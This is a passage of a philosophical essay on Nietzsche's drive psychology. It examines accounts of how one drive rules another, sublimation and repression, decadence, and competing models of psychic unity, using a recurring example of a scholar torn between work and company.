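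Nietzsche thinks that when a person fights a craving, her intellect is only the "blind instrument" of a rival drive. He concludes that she has no power over whether she wants to fight the craving, which method she picks or whether it succeeds. His examples of the rival drive are a drive to rest, the fear of disgrace, and love. Drawing up a timetable takes foresight, but the intellect could have that foresight without recognizing what makes it plan.

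*Daybreak* 109 explains how a drive wins a single conflict better than it explains how one drive rules another. On Tuesday a scholar's intellect may serve her craving for company by pointing out, as a reason to stop work, that tired people write badly. On Wednesday it may serve her drive to work by making a timetable. A ruling drive would have to enlist her intellect regularly, and the passage doesn't explain how it could.

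In his interview with Marshall, Riccardi applies the same idea to people who act against their better judgment. He says they judge themselves from the perspective of one drive while another moves them to act. If the scholar calls herself lazy as she walks to the dinner, she is judging herself from the perspective of her drive to work, while her craving for company makes her go. Her self-criticism is weak evidence that the drive to work ranks above the craving, since she may only be afraid of her editor.

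### Commands and contracts

In *Beyond Good and Evil* 19, Nietzsche describes willing in terms of command and obedience. He thinks that willing is complex and only the word is simple, although philosophers talk as if the will itself were simple. When the scholar makes herself write on Wednesday morning, she feels herself leaving one state and approaching another, feels some tension in her muscles, and has a commanding thought, "write now". Above all, she has what Nietzsche calls the affect of command, a feeling of superiority over something that must obey. Since she is also the one who must write, she feels the reluctance too.

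Nietzsche adds that we mostly will things when we can already expect obedience, so we come to believe that willing is enough to produce the action. If he is right, the feeling of command is poor evidence of power, because a drive may succeed as a result of arrangements that existed before any command.

The section, Nietzsche's best-known passage on inner command, never mentions drives. Riccardi points out in *Virtuous Homunculi* that it describes the body as a society of "many souls", but that the manuscript for the printer repeated the phrase about drives and affects from section 12 until Nietzsche changed it at the last stage. Riccardi thinks both phrases refer to drives, which are at once physical and mental, so they can be found in the body or in the soul. That is a reasonable guess, but the section still needs some interpretation before it applies to drives.

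*The Gay Science* 333 describes a different kind of order. Spinoza had advised people not to laugh at things, lament them or detest them, but to understand them. Nietzsche replies that understanding results from these same three impulses. Each first presents its one-sided view of the matter, and then they fight. Sometimes the fight ends in a kind of justice and a contract, under which each impulse survives and keeps its rights against the others.

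No drive rules under such a contract. The scholar's drives might settle on weekdays for the archive and Sundays for friends, and from outside this would look exactly like the timetable in *Daybreak* 109. The difference would appear if she began to need Sundays for her research. She would face a struggle if the two drives had only made a truce, but if the drive behind her research ruled, she would give up her Sundays without much trouble or start inviting her friends to the archive.

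Nietzsche's readers disagree about whether recognition or power gives a drive its rank. Talk of rights and contracts between drives suggests that they can acknowledge one another's claims. But in *Daybreak* 112 Nietzsche explains rights between people as degrees of power that others recognize and want to preserve, and he says that these rights lapse when the balance of power changes.

### Rank as authority

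Clark and Dudrick write that a drive has a higher rank "in virtue of being recognized as having a right to win" and not because it is able to win (quoted in Mollison 2023, *A Leibniz-Informed Approach to Nietzsche's Drive Psychology*). They compare the drives to a state, whose rulers are strong partly because people accept their right to rule.

Clark and Dudrick base their argument on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between explanation by causes and justification by reasons. Frost, for example, can cause a pipe to burst without the pipe having a reason to burst. They hold that no set of causes can account for a person's values. Since Nietzsche explains values by drives, they conclude that some drives must have authority over others, and that psychology can't be a purely natural science.

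This account explains the scholar's Tuesday evening well because it allows a drive to have a right to win and still lose, just as a government can be legitimate during a riot. Clark and Dudrick can therefore say that her work outranked her craving for company even while the craving was stronger.

Recognizing a right seems to take a mind, so the account risks the homuncular fallacy. Clark and Dudrick reply that we can explain the behaviour of apes and monkeys by their rank without supposing that they have conscious beliefs about their social position. Drives could be simpler still and not conscious at all.

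Riccardi answers that apes at least have perceptions and feelings, and could not form a hierarchy without them. Alfred Espinas, whose book on animal societies Nietzsche read, thought that rank among apes requires them to exchange thoughts through signs. Riccardi also finds a conflict between Sellars and Daniel Dennett, the two philosophers on whom Clark and Dudrick depend. Followers of Sellars usually attribute reasons only to creatures with language, which excludes apes. Dennett, from whom Clark and Dudrick take the idea of explaining a mind by simpler agents, allows such agents only because we can break them down into ever simpler ones, until a machine could do their jobs. Only causes are left at that point, and Clark and Dudrick claimed that causes were not enough.

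This seems right. The scholar herself may well recognize the claims of her work, but that doesn't rescue the account, because Clark and Dudrick wanted her drives to explain how she can do so.

### Rank as strength

Ken Gemes and Brian Leiter agree with Riccardi that drives differ in rank only by what they can cause. Gemes gives the example of someone who sees a fairly large animal nearby. If his drive to eat is stronger, his eyes and attention go to finding the quickest way to the animal, and if his drive to survive is stronger, they go to finding the quickest way out. The stronger drive takes up the resources the other would have needed, and neither drive has to recognize anything.

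Gemes, Leiter and Riccardi read Nietzsche's political language as shorthand for causal relations between drives. Riccardi shows that this was a common way of writing at the time. G. H. Schneider, the source of the cuckoo example, wrote that the strongest drive gains "dominance" over the others and necessarily leads to action. Schneider was plainly describing causes, so Nietzsche could have been doing the same.

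But if the dominant drive is the strongest one at the moment of choice, then the craving for company was dominant on Tuesday, and ruling is the same as winning. Riccardi avoids this conclusion by drawing on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. According to Hume, a master is someone whose situation gives him the power to direct some of another person's actions. He keeps that power while he is asleep and after a single act of disobedience. As Riccardi explained to Marshall, Schneider thought of drives as momentary impulses, while Nietzsche thought of them as lasting dispositions. A lasting disposition can keep its rank when it loses to another drive, which a momentary impulse can't do.

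Riccardi defines one drive's dominance over another partly as the ability to cause or recruit affects that inhibit the other drive's discharge, keeping the person from acting on it. To stay dominant, the drive must do this consistently. His main example is the criminal in *Twilight of the Idols*, a strong man whose liveliest drives have fused with suspicion, fear and dishonour because society punishes them. Whenever one of these drives stirs, a bad feeling comes with it, and in the end his feelings turn against his own instincts. The painful thought in *Daybreak* 109 works the same way.

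Most weeks, the scholar feels guilty when she is about to accept an invitation, and the guilt keeps her at her desk. On Tuesday the guilt was too weak to keep her there. Her drive to work still dominates in Riccardi's sense, because he treats dominance as an ability, and an ability can fail now and then.

To rule another drive, a drive must do more than inhibit it. Suppose the scholar were also afraid of crowds. Her fear might keep her at home more reliably than her guilt does, but it wouldn't decide what she did there. Her work holds back her craving for company and also leads her to particular people. Riccardi leaves room for this when he says "in part", and he adds in a note that pleasant affects probably help a drive along. He also described to Marshall how a parent's drive to care for his children makes him worried when they are in trouble, relieved when they get out of it and angry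 when someone treats them unfairly. If the scholar's work shapes her feelings this broadly, it can make some company enjoyable and make her feel guilty about the rest.

Mollison objects that facts about strength can't explain values. Even if we knew exactly how much each drive affects the scholar's feelings, we couldn't infer what she ought to do, and to think otherwise is to commit the naturalistic fallacy. Nietzsche himself mocks the idea of judging a piece of music by how much of it one can count (*The Gay Science* 373). Someone who reads Nietzsche as Leiter does could reply that Nietzsche doesn't believe in facts about value, so there are none to explain. Mollison finds this reply unacceptable because Nietzsche's attacks on Christian morality would then express only his personal taste.

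Another reply requires fewer commitments. A psychologist can explain why the scholar thinks she ought to write without proving that she ought to. Mollison maintains that bare causes can't explain even the thought, because they are too different from it. But the naturalistic fallacy is a mistake about what follows from what, and a cause need not resemble its effect.

### Causes and ends together

Mollison thinks that Nietzsche's readers don't have to choose between authority and strength. He draws on G. W. Leibniz (1646–1716), who held that we can explain the same events both by causes and by ends without contradiction. For example, we can explain why a ray of light bends when it enters water by describing the mechanism, or by saying that light takes the easiest path, as if that were its goal.

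Leibniz thought that the world consists of monads, simple substances that have perceptions and appetites, and that some monads dominate others. One monad acts on another when its perceptions become clearer as the other's become more confused, and when its appetite explains the changes in the other better than the other's own appetite does. Mollison drops the substances, which Nietzsche would have rejected, and applies the rest of this account to drives. From outside, we see drives with more or less causal power, and from inside, according to Mollison, we find a ranking of ends. One drive dominates another by overpowering or incorporating it, so that the weaker drive's energy goes toward the stronger one's end.

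Explanation is a good test of whether one drive rules another. The scholar's craving for company explains why she went out on Tuesday, but her work explains why she went out in this city, with these people, and sat where she did. If that is true of most of her evenings, her work explains more about her social life than her wish for company does, except why she has one at all.

This account has to avoid the homuncular fallacy too, since perceiving and wanting sound like things people do. Mollison replies that an amoeba adjusts its pursuits to its surroundings without being a person, and that a drive "perceives" only in the sense that it retains information. Riccardi objects that Nietzsche rejected explanations by purpose and saw "a disguised polytheism" in Leibniz's monads. Mollison answers that Nietzsche denied only that nature as a whole has a purpose and that conscious purposes steer our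 actions. Drives still need aims, or nothing would distinguish one drive from another, and Riccardi himself calls them goal-directed.

Mollison's distinction between inside and outside is less convincing. Nietzsche thinks that most of our drives and their relations are hidden from us, so the scholar has no inside view of their ranking. She has to infer it from where she lives and who her friends are, as anyone else would. In reply to a related worry, Mollison says that introspection simplifies our motives but doesn't invent them. But a view that leaves out most of the drives can't show how they rank. Drives can be described by their aims and by their causes, but an outside observer can give both descriptions. This leaves a causal account with a better test of whether one drive rules another than Riccardi's definition supplies.

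Mollison also suggests how a drive's aim could become a value. As a drive incorporates its rivals, its characteristic feelings become habitual, and a person may keep feeling them when the drive is not dominant. This would explain why the scholar thinks about her chapter during dinner. Mollison calls the suggestion "exceedingly tentative" and admits that the texts can't settle which account is Nietzsche's.

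### Ruling by making things attractive

Creasy (2024), in *Nietzschean Decadence as Psychic Disunity*, describes how one drive could direct another without giving it orders. Each drive has its own affective orientation, but a person sees her surroundings from only one perspective at a time, and her dominant drive strongly shapes that perspective. Her other drives then have to respond to the world as it already appears to her.

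The scholar's drive to work makes the archive look exciting, so she moves near it. It also makes people who know about old manuscripts look interesting, so she goes to the seminar where they meet. When she becomes lonely, these are the people she knows and would like to see, so she phones one of them and they talk about manuscripts. Her drive to work has directed her craving for company because both drives affected the same woman, and she did what looked good to her. No message passed from one drive to the other, and nothing above them decided between them.

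Creasy thinks the same process can have two results. The dominant drive can recruit another drive for its own purposes, which is sublimation, or block the other's expression, which is repression. Her explanation of both requires only that a drive affect how things look to a person and how that person behaves. It doesn't require drives that literally recognize, persuade or command, or a self over and above the drives, like the ego in Freud's later theory.

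This account is still causal, so it agrees with Riccardi on the main point. It improves on his definition by giving attraction as large a role as inhibition. It also explains how a ruling drive can lose. After three weeks alone, the scholar's craving for company is strong enough to make the dinner look better than the chapter. The craving shapes most of what she sees that evening, but only within the circle of friends and the city that her work has already given her.

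A scholar's circumstances can outlast the drive that produced them. If she lost interest in scholarship ten years ago, she might still live by the archive and dine with historians out of habit, even though the drive toward scholarship no longer rules her other drives. Her address and her friends are evidence of which drive rules, but the answer depends on what she would do if the archive moved.

Creasy admits that this process may not explain every case. Some thoughts never reach awareness, and some possible actions never occur to a person, and it isn't obvious that a change in what attracts the person explains this. Creasy expects that the struggle for power among the drives can explain these cases too, though perhaps not simply. This is more a hope than an explanation, but the cases she does explain are enough to show that one drive can rule another without either being an agent.

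### Will to power

Nietzsche calls the power in question the will to power. On a common reading, which Creasy follows, it is the form that every drive's striving takes, not a separate drive to dominate people that some have and others lack. In *Beyond Good and Evil* 36, Nietzsche proposes to explain our whole life of drives as the development of one basic form of will, which he calls the will to power. He states this as a supposition, though he also claims the thesis as his own.

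On this reading, a drive seeks to grow in its characteristic activity and to overcome whatever resists it. The scholar's drive to find things out pursues knowledge in this way, without having power as a second aim. Easy questions soon bore her, so she looks for harder ones, and she would be disappointed if the archive answered all her questions in an afternoon. Her craving for company takes the same form when acquaintances no longer satisfy her and she wants close friends.

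Scholars disagree about how far Nietzsche meant to extend the idea. Mollison takes no side on whether it applies only to minds, to all living things, or to every force in nature. The account of drives requires only that it apply to minds.

The will to power helps explain why Nietzsche says that every drive wants to be master. A growing drive needs time, attention and energy, which the person's other drives need too. Those drives can resist its growth, but they can also contribute to it, as the scholar's friendships do when they bring her new questions. Ruling the other drives is therefore one way for a drive to grow.

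A drive doesn't have to grow at another's expense. A scholar's friendships, for example, could become closer for years without taking anything from her research. Nor does the will to power determine which drive will rule, since it is the same in all of them. In *The Gay Science* 333, Nietzsche describes the impulses to laugh, lament and detest as each pressing its own view as hard as it can, and they end in a contract in which none rules the others.

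## Unity under a ruling drive

According to the predominance model, a self is unified when one drive, or a small group of drives, organizes all the rest. The main source of the model is Richardson's *Nietzsche's System* (1996). Richardson writes that drive A rules drive B insofar as A has turned B toward A's own end, so that B "now participates in A's distinctive activity". For example, a scholar whose work determines where she lives and whom she sees has one drive that rules another. Her self is unified if that drive also organizes her many other drives, perhaps to compete, to be admired, to have sex and to look after people.

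Creasy, who traces how later readers developed this idea, adds a condition. The ruling drive has to bring the others into a coherent whole "without conflictual-ambivalent remainder". The remainder is any drive that the ruling drive dominates but has no place for, and that goes on pulling the person another way. On the full model, then, a person is unified when:

- one drive, or a small group of drives, directs how her other drives find expression;
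- it does this by giving each of them a part in its own activity; and
- no drive remains that still moves her against the rest.

The last condition separates unity from tyranny, and it is also the hardest to make precise.

### How one drive can contain another

Richardson describes the subordinate drive as "telically contained" in the ruling drive's end and activity (*telos* is Greek for an end). Suppose the scholar falls in love with another historian. Her sex drive still aims at sexual activity, but the couple also read each other's drafts and travel to the same archives, so the affair becomes part of how she finds things out. Richardson insists that drives contained in this way "keep their own characters". They bring their own patterns and viewpoints, so the ruling drive's activity becomes richer as well as larger.

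Bernard Reginster puts the same two drives in the opposite order. He describes a sophisticated seducer whose drive to knowledge and artistic drive serve his sex drive. The seducer wants to learn about the woman and make himself attractive to her. In time, a seduction that involved neither knowledge nor beauty would strike him as crude. The subordinate drives have changed what he looks for, although his aim is still seduction. The example also shows that a person can meet the model's conditions whichever drive rules.

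Richardson's later book, *Nietzsche's Values* (2020), explains why a ruling drive would preserve its rivals' characters. He takes power to be growth by incorporation, in which a competing force survives and its abilities come to serve something else. Katsafanas (2021), in *Review of John Richardson, Nietzsche's Values*, contrasts this with Reginster's view that the will to power aims at overcoming resistance. A person could overcome one small resistance after another without growing. The scholar who resists a temptation every evening overcomes plenty of resistance, but her work gains only the time. If she loves a fellow historian, her work gains a reader who catches her mistakes.

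Katsafanas objects that people also grow by writing novels and climbing mountains, where there is no opposing will to incorporate. This objection counts against Richardson's claim about life in general, but it matters less for the predominance model, because there the resistance comes from other drives.

Gemes (2009), in *Freud and Nietzsche on sublimation*, calls this process sublimation, a term most readers know from Freud. He argues that repression breaks up the self and sublimation integrates it. Creasy reports that, for Gemes, a sublimated drive exchanges its primary aim for a secondary one that suits the ruling drive. She agrees with Luke Phillips that this goes too far, because a drive's aim identifies it, so a drive with a new aim would be a different drive. On their view, the old aim has to survive inside the ruling drive's aim.

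The disagreement matters for people who take no lovers. Pearson (2018), in *Nietzsche on the necessity of repression*, quotes two examples of sublimation from Walter Kaufmann, whose book on Nietzsche did much to make the idea standard. In one, a barbarian's desire to torture his enemy becomes a desire to defeat a rival at the Olympic Games. In the other, someone channels a sexual impulse into creative work and never satisfies it directly. Both accounts easily fit the barbarian, because beating a rival is still aggressive. The creative work fits Gemes's account, but on Creasy's it would have to be a kind of sexual activity.

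Creasy cites a notebook entry in which Nietzsche claims that artistic conception and the sexual act use the same force. But a drive's force is different from its aim, and another activity can use that force without expressing the drive. If sublimation can change a drive's aim, we can't distinguish a sublimated sex drive from one that has disappeared and left a scholar with more energy for her work. It seems better to keep the aim fixed and accept that sublimation is rarer than Kaufmann thought.

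### One scholar under strain

Mollison gives an example of how an intellectual drive can dominate a sex drive. It can repress the sex drive, which produces a life of celibate scholarship, or integrate it, so that the scholar chooses partners for their minds. The sex drive could also be eliminated, weakening until it no longer moves the scholar. She would then be celibate too, and nobody could tell her from the scholar who represses the drive as long as the repressed drive stayed in check.

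The difference would show under strain. Suppose a rival proves that the manuscript the scholar has spent ten years on is a forgery, and for some months her work no longer seems worth doing.

If she has repressed her sex drive, she is in danger. Creasy points out that a repressed drive keeps producing urges, which hurt because the person can't act on them. The drive's way of seeing things can also intrude at any moment. Now that the work has lost its attraction, little is holding the drive back. We should expect something sudden and out of proportion, such as a reckless affair, and the thought that she has wasted her youth on old paper. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Nietzsche compares such drives to wild dogs in the cellar.

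If she has sublimated the drive, she has no such store of frustration, but she may not be calm. She and her lover have talked about manuscripts for years, and the subject is now painful. The affair may suffer because her work has, or her lover may bring her back to the archive. Either way, her two drives should strengthen or weaken together, since each has come to depend on the other.

An eliminated drive neither breaks out nor helps the scholar. The same differences show in how scholars react to an attractive stranger who cares nothing for manuscripts. The scholar who eliminated the drive doesn't notice him, the one who sublimated it finds him good-looking and a little dull, and the one who repressed it is so agitated that she leaves the room.

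These predictions are useful because introspection is a poor guide. Mollison doubts that a person could tell by looking inward whether she was tyrannizing a drive or only weakening it for a while in order to integrate it. He also doubts that she could tell an integrated drive from a missing one. Her behaviour at a single time may not show this either. Nietzsche wrote in a notebook entry (KSA 12:1[122]) that putting the affects into service may require a long tyranny over them, after which they regain their freedom and serve willingly. Creasy accepts this, but adds that sublimation is incomplete until the subordinate drive finds expression. A scholar who is repressing her sex drive at thirty might therefore be partway through sublimating it.

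### Getting rid of a drive

Kaufmann and Gemes both think that Nietzsche prefers sublimation to getting rid of drives, and they have good evidence. In *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche accuses the church of treating the passions by castration, and complains that it never asks how one might spiritualize a desire. Pearson argues that this is only half of Nietzsche's view. Besides *Daybreak* 109, where a drive withers through long abstinence, he points to these passages:

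- In *The Gay Science* 290, people who "give style" to their characters add second nature in one place and remove a piece of first nature in another.
- In section 24 of the *Genealogy*'s second essay, Nietzsche proposes to turn bad conscience, the cruelty that people direct at themselves, against inclinations that are hostile to life.
- In *The Antichrist* 7, he calls on philosophers to take a knife to Christian pity.
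- In *Twilight of the Idols*, he writes that a rational education would have paralysed one of the modern person's conflicting systems of instinct so that another could grow strong.
- In a notebook entry, he looks forward to destroying certain drives as enemies.

Pearson thinks these passages follow from Nietzsche's general idea of how anything becomes a unity. Nietzsche had read the anatomist Wilhelm Roux, who described the body as a struggle among its parts for food and space. Roux held that a part that takes in food must also get rid of waste, which would otherwise poison it. Nietzsche likewise lists excretion among the basic functions of life in *Beyond Good and Evil* 36, where he discusses our life of drives. On Pearson's reading, a person should sublimate the drives she can use and eliminate the ones that only harm her. Pearson therefore takes Nietzsche's attack on castration to be aimed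 at people who choose it without thinking, who have no other method, or who use it on drives that life depends on.

Pearson claims only that Nietzsche did not always prefer sublimation, and the passages together are enough to show this, though some are weaker evidence than others. *Daybreak* 109 is the clearest. The passage from *Twilight* is about paralysing an instinct, which isn't the same as removing it, and Creasy cites it as an example of suppression that can prepare for sublimation. *The Gay Science* 290 is about traits of character, and Nietzsche adds there that people conceal or reinterpret what they can't remove. Pearson admits that Nietzsche often avoids the word "drive" for the life-denying dispositions he wants to destroy. Pearson also quotes a note in which Nietzsche denies that anything in the mind is ever destroyed, though that note is about ideas.

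It is harder to say how anyone could know that she had eliminated a drive, since Nietzsche warns that drives without an outlet turn inward and do harm. Pearson suggests, as a charitable guess, that only the drives we can't live without come back. Someone might lose a drive to avoid meat, for example, and keep the drive to eat. By this standard, the scholar would be unwise to attack her sex drive, which Nietzsche counts among the basic ones, because the attempt would probably end in repression.

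Creasy follows Richard Elliott in accepting that elimination can contribute to unity. But this seems to make unity too easy to achieve. A woman who lost every drive except the drive to collect stamps would count as unified, because she would have no other drives left.

### The note of 1884

Nietzsche would not have admired the stamp collector, for reasons he gives in a note of 1884 (KSA 11:27[59]). He claims that human beings, unlike animals, have bred many opposed drives in themselves, and that this has made them masters of the earth. Moralities, he says, are local orders of rank among these drives, which keep people from perishing of their contradictions. The ruling drive's opponent, "weakened, refined", stimulates the ruling drive's activity.

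Mollison takes three criteria of greatness from this note. The first two are having as many drives as possible, which rules out the stamp collector, and having drives as strong as a person can bear, which rules out someone with a hundred faint interests. The third is harder to state because Nietzsche seems to want both unity and tension. He wants a master drive, but he also cites Shakespeare as someone whose instincts drive powerfully against one another. Complete harmony would remove that tension, but if the tension had no limit, the result would be anarchy.

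Repression could give the self both unity and tension, since a tyrannical drive rules the drives it represses while remaining in conflict with them. Mollison rejects this model because Nietzsche condemns such repression in Socrates. He proposes instead that the unity lies in the ruling drive's relation to its subordinates, while the tension is among the subordinates themselves. The ruling drive incorporates them, maintains their conflict and makes use of it.

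His example is a person whose intellectual drive rules a drive toward community and an aggressive drive. When she discusses someone's argument, the drive toward community makes her state it as charitably as she can, and then the aggressive drive makes her object to it as forcefully as she can. Her criticism is better than it would be if she were only charitable or only forceful.

This attractive idea isn't quite what Nietzsche wrote in the note. The opposition he describes there is partly between the master drive and its own opposite, and he expects the opposite to be weaker as a result. That weakening is hard to reconcile with his wish for drives of the greatest strength. Translations of the note also differ. Mollison quotes one in which Shakespeare's instincts are "bound together", which suggests that they form a whole. Pearson quotes one in which they are "controlled", and gives the German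 word, *gebändigt*, which is used for taming animals. A tamed animal may be serving its master or merely held in check, so the note is weak evidence that Nietzsche required incorporation.

Mollison's reading has better support in the published books. In *Beyond Good and Evil* 212, Nietzsche defines greatness as being both multiple and whole, and a self that suppressed most of its drives would hardly count as whole. In section 200, he contrasts people who only want the war inside them to end with people such as Caesar, for whom the war is one more stimulus to life. People of Caesar's kind have also inherited and cultivated a skill in waging war with themselves. The passage fits Mollison's idea that a great person uses her conflicts, though Nietzsche doesn't say there that the useful conflicts are all between subordinate drives.

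### Goethe

Nietzsche's favourite example of a person who became whole is Johann Wolfgang von Goethe (1749–1832), who wrote poems, plays and novels, studied plants and colours, and helped govern the duchy of Weimar. In *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche praises him for wanting totality and for fighting the separation of reason, sensibility, feeling and will. Goethe took as much as he could into himself, and his ideal was a person strong enough to allow himself "the entire expanse and wealth of naturalness" while controlling himself.

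Goethe meets the criteria of number and strength as well as anyone, and he is also a good example of a person without repression. In the third essay of the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche says that Goethe, like the Persian poet Hafiz, took his unstable balance between "animal and angel" as a further reason to live. Creasy uses the passage to show that a person's sensuality and higher pursuits need not conflict.

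It is less clear that Goethe had a ruling drive. Nietzsche doesn't name one when he praises Goethe in *Twilight*. The drive to write is a doubtful candidate, because Goethe spent years on optics that he could have spent on plays, and it would be hard to show that the optics served the plays. A drive toward totality is doubtful too, because totality isn't a characteristic activity in the way that fighting or finding things out is. A drive toward having all one's drives in order would assume the unity that the model ought to explain.

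Defenders of the model can reply that it allows a small group of drives to rule, and Goethe's poetry and science may have ruled together. That is plausible, but the drives in the group would still need some order among themselves that doesn't depend on one ruling the others. Pearson describes the healthy self as a "tense and shifting federation of drives", in which command passes to whichever drive or alliance is strongest at the time. This fits Goethe better than a single lasting ruler does, but it also brings his unity closer to the contract in *The Gay Science* 333, where no drive rules.

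### Decadence

Nietzsche calls the failure of order among the drives decadence, usually using the French word *décadence*. He took much of the idea from the French critic Paul Bourget, whose essays of 1883 he read closely. Bourget described society as an organism that flourishes when a central principle integrates its many different forces and becomes decadent when this integration fails. Nietzsche applied this idea to the individual. In *The Case of Wagner* he writes of an "anarchy of the atom" and of a whole that no longer lives. He also drew on the physician Charles Féré, who equated degeneration with weakness of will and blamed it on surroundings that overstimulate people until they can't resist anything.

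Nietzsche used the word "decadence" loosely in his last books, sometimes as little more than an insult. He also gave several "formulas" for it that don't match. In one, the decadent has to fight his instincts, and in another he instinctively chooses what harms him. Creasy argues that a single condition underlies all these uses, the lack of a force that integrates a person's drives, and that the decadent's poor choices and weak will follow from it.

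In one form of this lack, the drives are merely uncoordinated. Creasy's example is the last man in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, who avoids risk, commits himself to nothing and treats everything he does as a pastime. He follows his whims, but none of them is strong enough to cause much trouble.

In some people, strong drives oppose one another. Nietzsche describes such people in *Beyond Good and Evil* 200 as having drives and standards of value that fight and rarely let each other rest. They swing from one course to another or can't act at all. If the scholar's sex drive and her drive to work were in open conflict, she would start love affairs and resent the time they took, then sit in the archive thinking about them.

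Creasy uses the term "repressed decadence" for cases in which one drive tyrannizes the others and the person looks unified. Such a person has a strong will, pursues a single end and may get better at it for years. Creasy's main examples are Socrates, the fanatic and the composer Richard Wagner. These cases are difficult for her definition of decadence because a tyrannical drive does organize a life. She covers them by writing that decadents lack an *ideal* organizing force, so her definition depends on what makes the force ideal.

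Creasy's account of decadence still does better than its main rival, Jacqueline Scott's. Scott treats decadence as a decay of the instincts that lead to growth, which sooner or later makes a person's values lose their appeal. But Nietzsche calls fanatics decadents in *The Antichrist*, and fanatics hold on to their values with great success and often grow more powerful. Creasy can explain this, because a person may hold one value firmly by stifling the drives that would have led him to others.

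Creasy also distinguishes decadence from degeneration. A person is decadent while his drives are disunited, and he degenerates if the conflict continues and his will weakens. This distinction helps explain Nietzsche's odd claim in *Ecce Homo* that he is both a decadent and the opposite. Nietzsche had gone through periods of inner conflict and thought he had come out of them stronger. Creasy notes that Nietzsche may have been lucky, since it isn't obvious how a decadent could be strong enough to cure himself.

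### Socrates and the fanatic

According to *Twilight of the Idols*, Socrates's instincts were in anarchy, and he mastered them by making reason a tyrant. Nietzsche doesn't deny that this worked. Socrates impressed all Athens because many Athenians had the same trouble and wanted the same cure. But Nietzsche thinks the cure was an emergency measure. Socrates had no choice about being rational, had to keep fighting his instincts, and in the end was glad to drink the poison.

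Creasy develops the case using the same two drives as in the scholar's. She supposes that Socrates' ruling drive is his drive to knowledge and that it holds down his sex drive without removing it. His urges continue, so he is frustrated and torn, whether or not he knows why. Creasy stresses that the strength of his drive to knowledge doesn't explain this, because a strong drive to knowledge could have drawn his sex drive into the search for truth. She suggests that his drive to knowledge became repressive partly because it had fixed on one object, disinterested truth, which a person can supposedly reach only by setting his feelings aside.

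Whether a ruling drive sublimates or represses another drive depends partly on the object the ruling drive has settled on. A scholar who thinks that good history requires detachment has no use for the drive to love in research and may repress it, while one who thinks that good history requires sympathy may sublimate that drive into the work.

The example is historically doubtful. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates is seventy and has three sons, two of them still children, and he often flirts in Plato's dialogues. Creasy takes Nietzsche's remark that Socrates was "amorous" as a sign that the drive was still there under repression, but it could equally be a sign that he had sublimated it. Mollison observes that Socrates would have said his appetites served his love of the truth, and argues that a man may be a tyrant over himself without knowing it. But if nothing Socrates said or did could count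 as evidence against Nietzsche's diagnosis, the diagnosis isn't worth much.

The fanatic is a better case because we can describe the signs in advance. In *The Gay Science* 347, Nietzsche traces the need for a firm belief to an "instinct of weakness". The fanatic can't give himself direction, so he clings to a cause that directs him and lets him at last enjoy the feeling of willing something. Katsafanas describes fanatics as wholeheartedly devoted. Creasy disagrees because she thinks a fanatic keeps up his devotion by repressing every drive that conflicts with it. Reginster likewise thinks repression makes fanatics fragile.

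Suppose two people have devoted their lives to the same political party. One has friends outside the party, enjoys arguing with them and uses what he learns to write better pamphlets. The other has dropped his old friends and can't hear criticism without rage. If the party is disgraced, we should expect the first man to be sad and to look for another way of doing the same kind of work. The second is more likely to collapse, or to join the party's worst enemies and hate his former comrades just as loudly. Many fanatics do keep their faith until they die. Creasy claims only that tyranny over the drives makes a breakdown likely, and a man who is never tested may never have one.

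### What counts as a remainder

These two men supposedly differ in that only the fanatic has a conflicting remainder. But the model would be circular if a remainder were simply whatever keeps a person from being unified. It would be no better to define repression as rule that leaves a remainder and then claim to have discovered that repression prevents unity.

We could avoid circularity by defining a remainder as a drive that still moves the person although her ruling drive blocks its expression, but this would make the standard for unity too strict. The scholar who loves a fellow historian sometimes stays in the library when she would rather be in bed with him, and for that evening her work blocks her sex drive. If one such evening were enough to make that drive a remainder, nobody would be unified.

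Richardson holds that subordinate drives keep their own characters, and Nietzsche thinks that every drive seeks to grow and become master. A subordinate drive would then always press for more than the ruling drive gives it, so some conflict would remain in every self with more than one drive. Only someone like the stamp collector would be entirely free of it. Creasy acknowledges that her standard is extremely demanding, but on this reading nobody Nietzsche admires could meet it.

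*Beyond Good and Evil* 200 suggests that the weak man and Caesar differ in how conflict between their drives affects them, since both inherit drives that fight each other. Mollison's proposal helps explain this difference because it allows conflict that serves the ruling drive. We can ask whether the conflict helps the person do her main work better, as it does for the critic who is both kind and fierce.

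Socrates would pass this test, though, if it were the only one. Nietzsche thinks that Socrates became so rational *because* his instincts were in revolt, so his inner conflict produced his ruling drive. He fails only if we also ask whether his other drives get any expression. Together, the two questions give a workable condition. A drive is a remainder if it still moves a person but her ruling drive leaves it no regular outlet for its own aim. A drive that has such an outlet may conflict with her other drives, and the conflict may benefit her.

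This condition allows inner tension and is not circular. It also explains why the model includes the elimination of some drives. If a woman has a drive to humiliate people that her ruling drive cannot use, she will stay divided until that drive withers. But the condition makes unity a matter of degree, because Nietzsche does not say how regular a drive's outlet has to be.

This account of unity also counts as unified some people whom Nietzsche despised. Suppose that love of comfort governs everything the last man does. He eats, works, flirts and quarrels a little, always within the limits of comfort, and every drive in him has an outlet. He would then be a counterexample to Creasy's description of him as uncoordinated, because one drive would rule all the others. Nietzsche could still look down on him for having so few drives and such weak ones, but not for lacking unity.

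## Unity between drives and reflection

On Katsafanas's account, a person is unified when she approves of what her drives lead her to do and would still approve if she understood those drives better. He thinks it is a mistake to look for unity among the drives themselves, which can be in some disorder even in a unified person.

Katsafanas (2016), in *Nietzsche’s Account of Self-Conscious Agency*, gives two reasons for rejecting the predominance model. First, the strongest part of a person has no special claim to be the person. When an alcoholic struggles against his craving but it wins and pushes his other motives aside, we don't usually think he is then most fully himself. Second, Nietzsche himself warns in *Beyond Good and Evil* 41 against becoming, as a whole, the victim of some detail in oneself.

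These reasons count against the simple view that any drive strong enough to dominate a person unifies him, but not against the version of the model that Creasy defends. The alcoholic still struggles against his craving, so some other drive opposes it, and Creasy wouldn't call him unified either. The detail Nietzsche mentions in BGE 41 is hospitality, and he worries about rich natures who give themselves away too freely. A person isn't the victim of a ruling drive that gives all her other drives a part in its activity.

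Katsafanas has a better argument from the self-deception Nietzsche describes throughout the *Genealogy*. Suppose a Christian believes that he helps the poor out of compassion, but he also enjoys his power over them and would be appalled to find this out. Katsafanas thinks this man is divided from himself because he approves of his charity only as long as he doesn't know where it comes from. Ignorance alone wouldn't divide him, since everyone is ignorant of most of what moves them.

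### Approval that survives the facts

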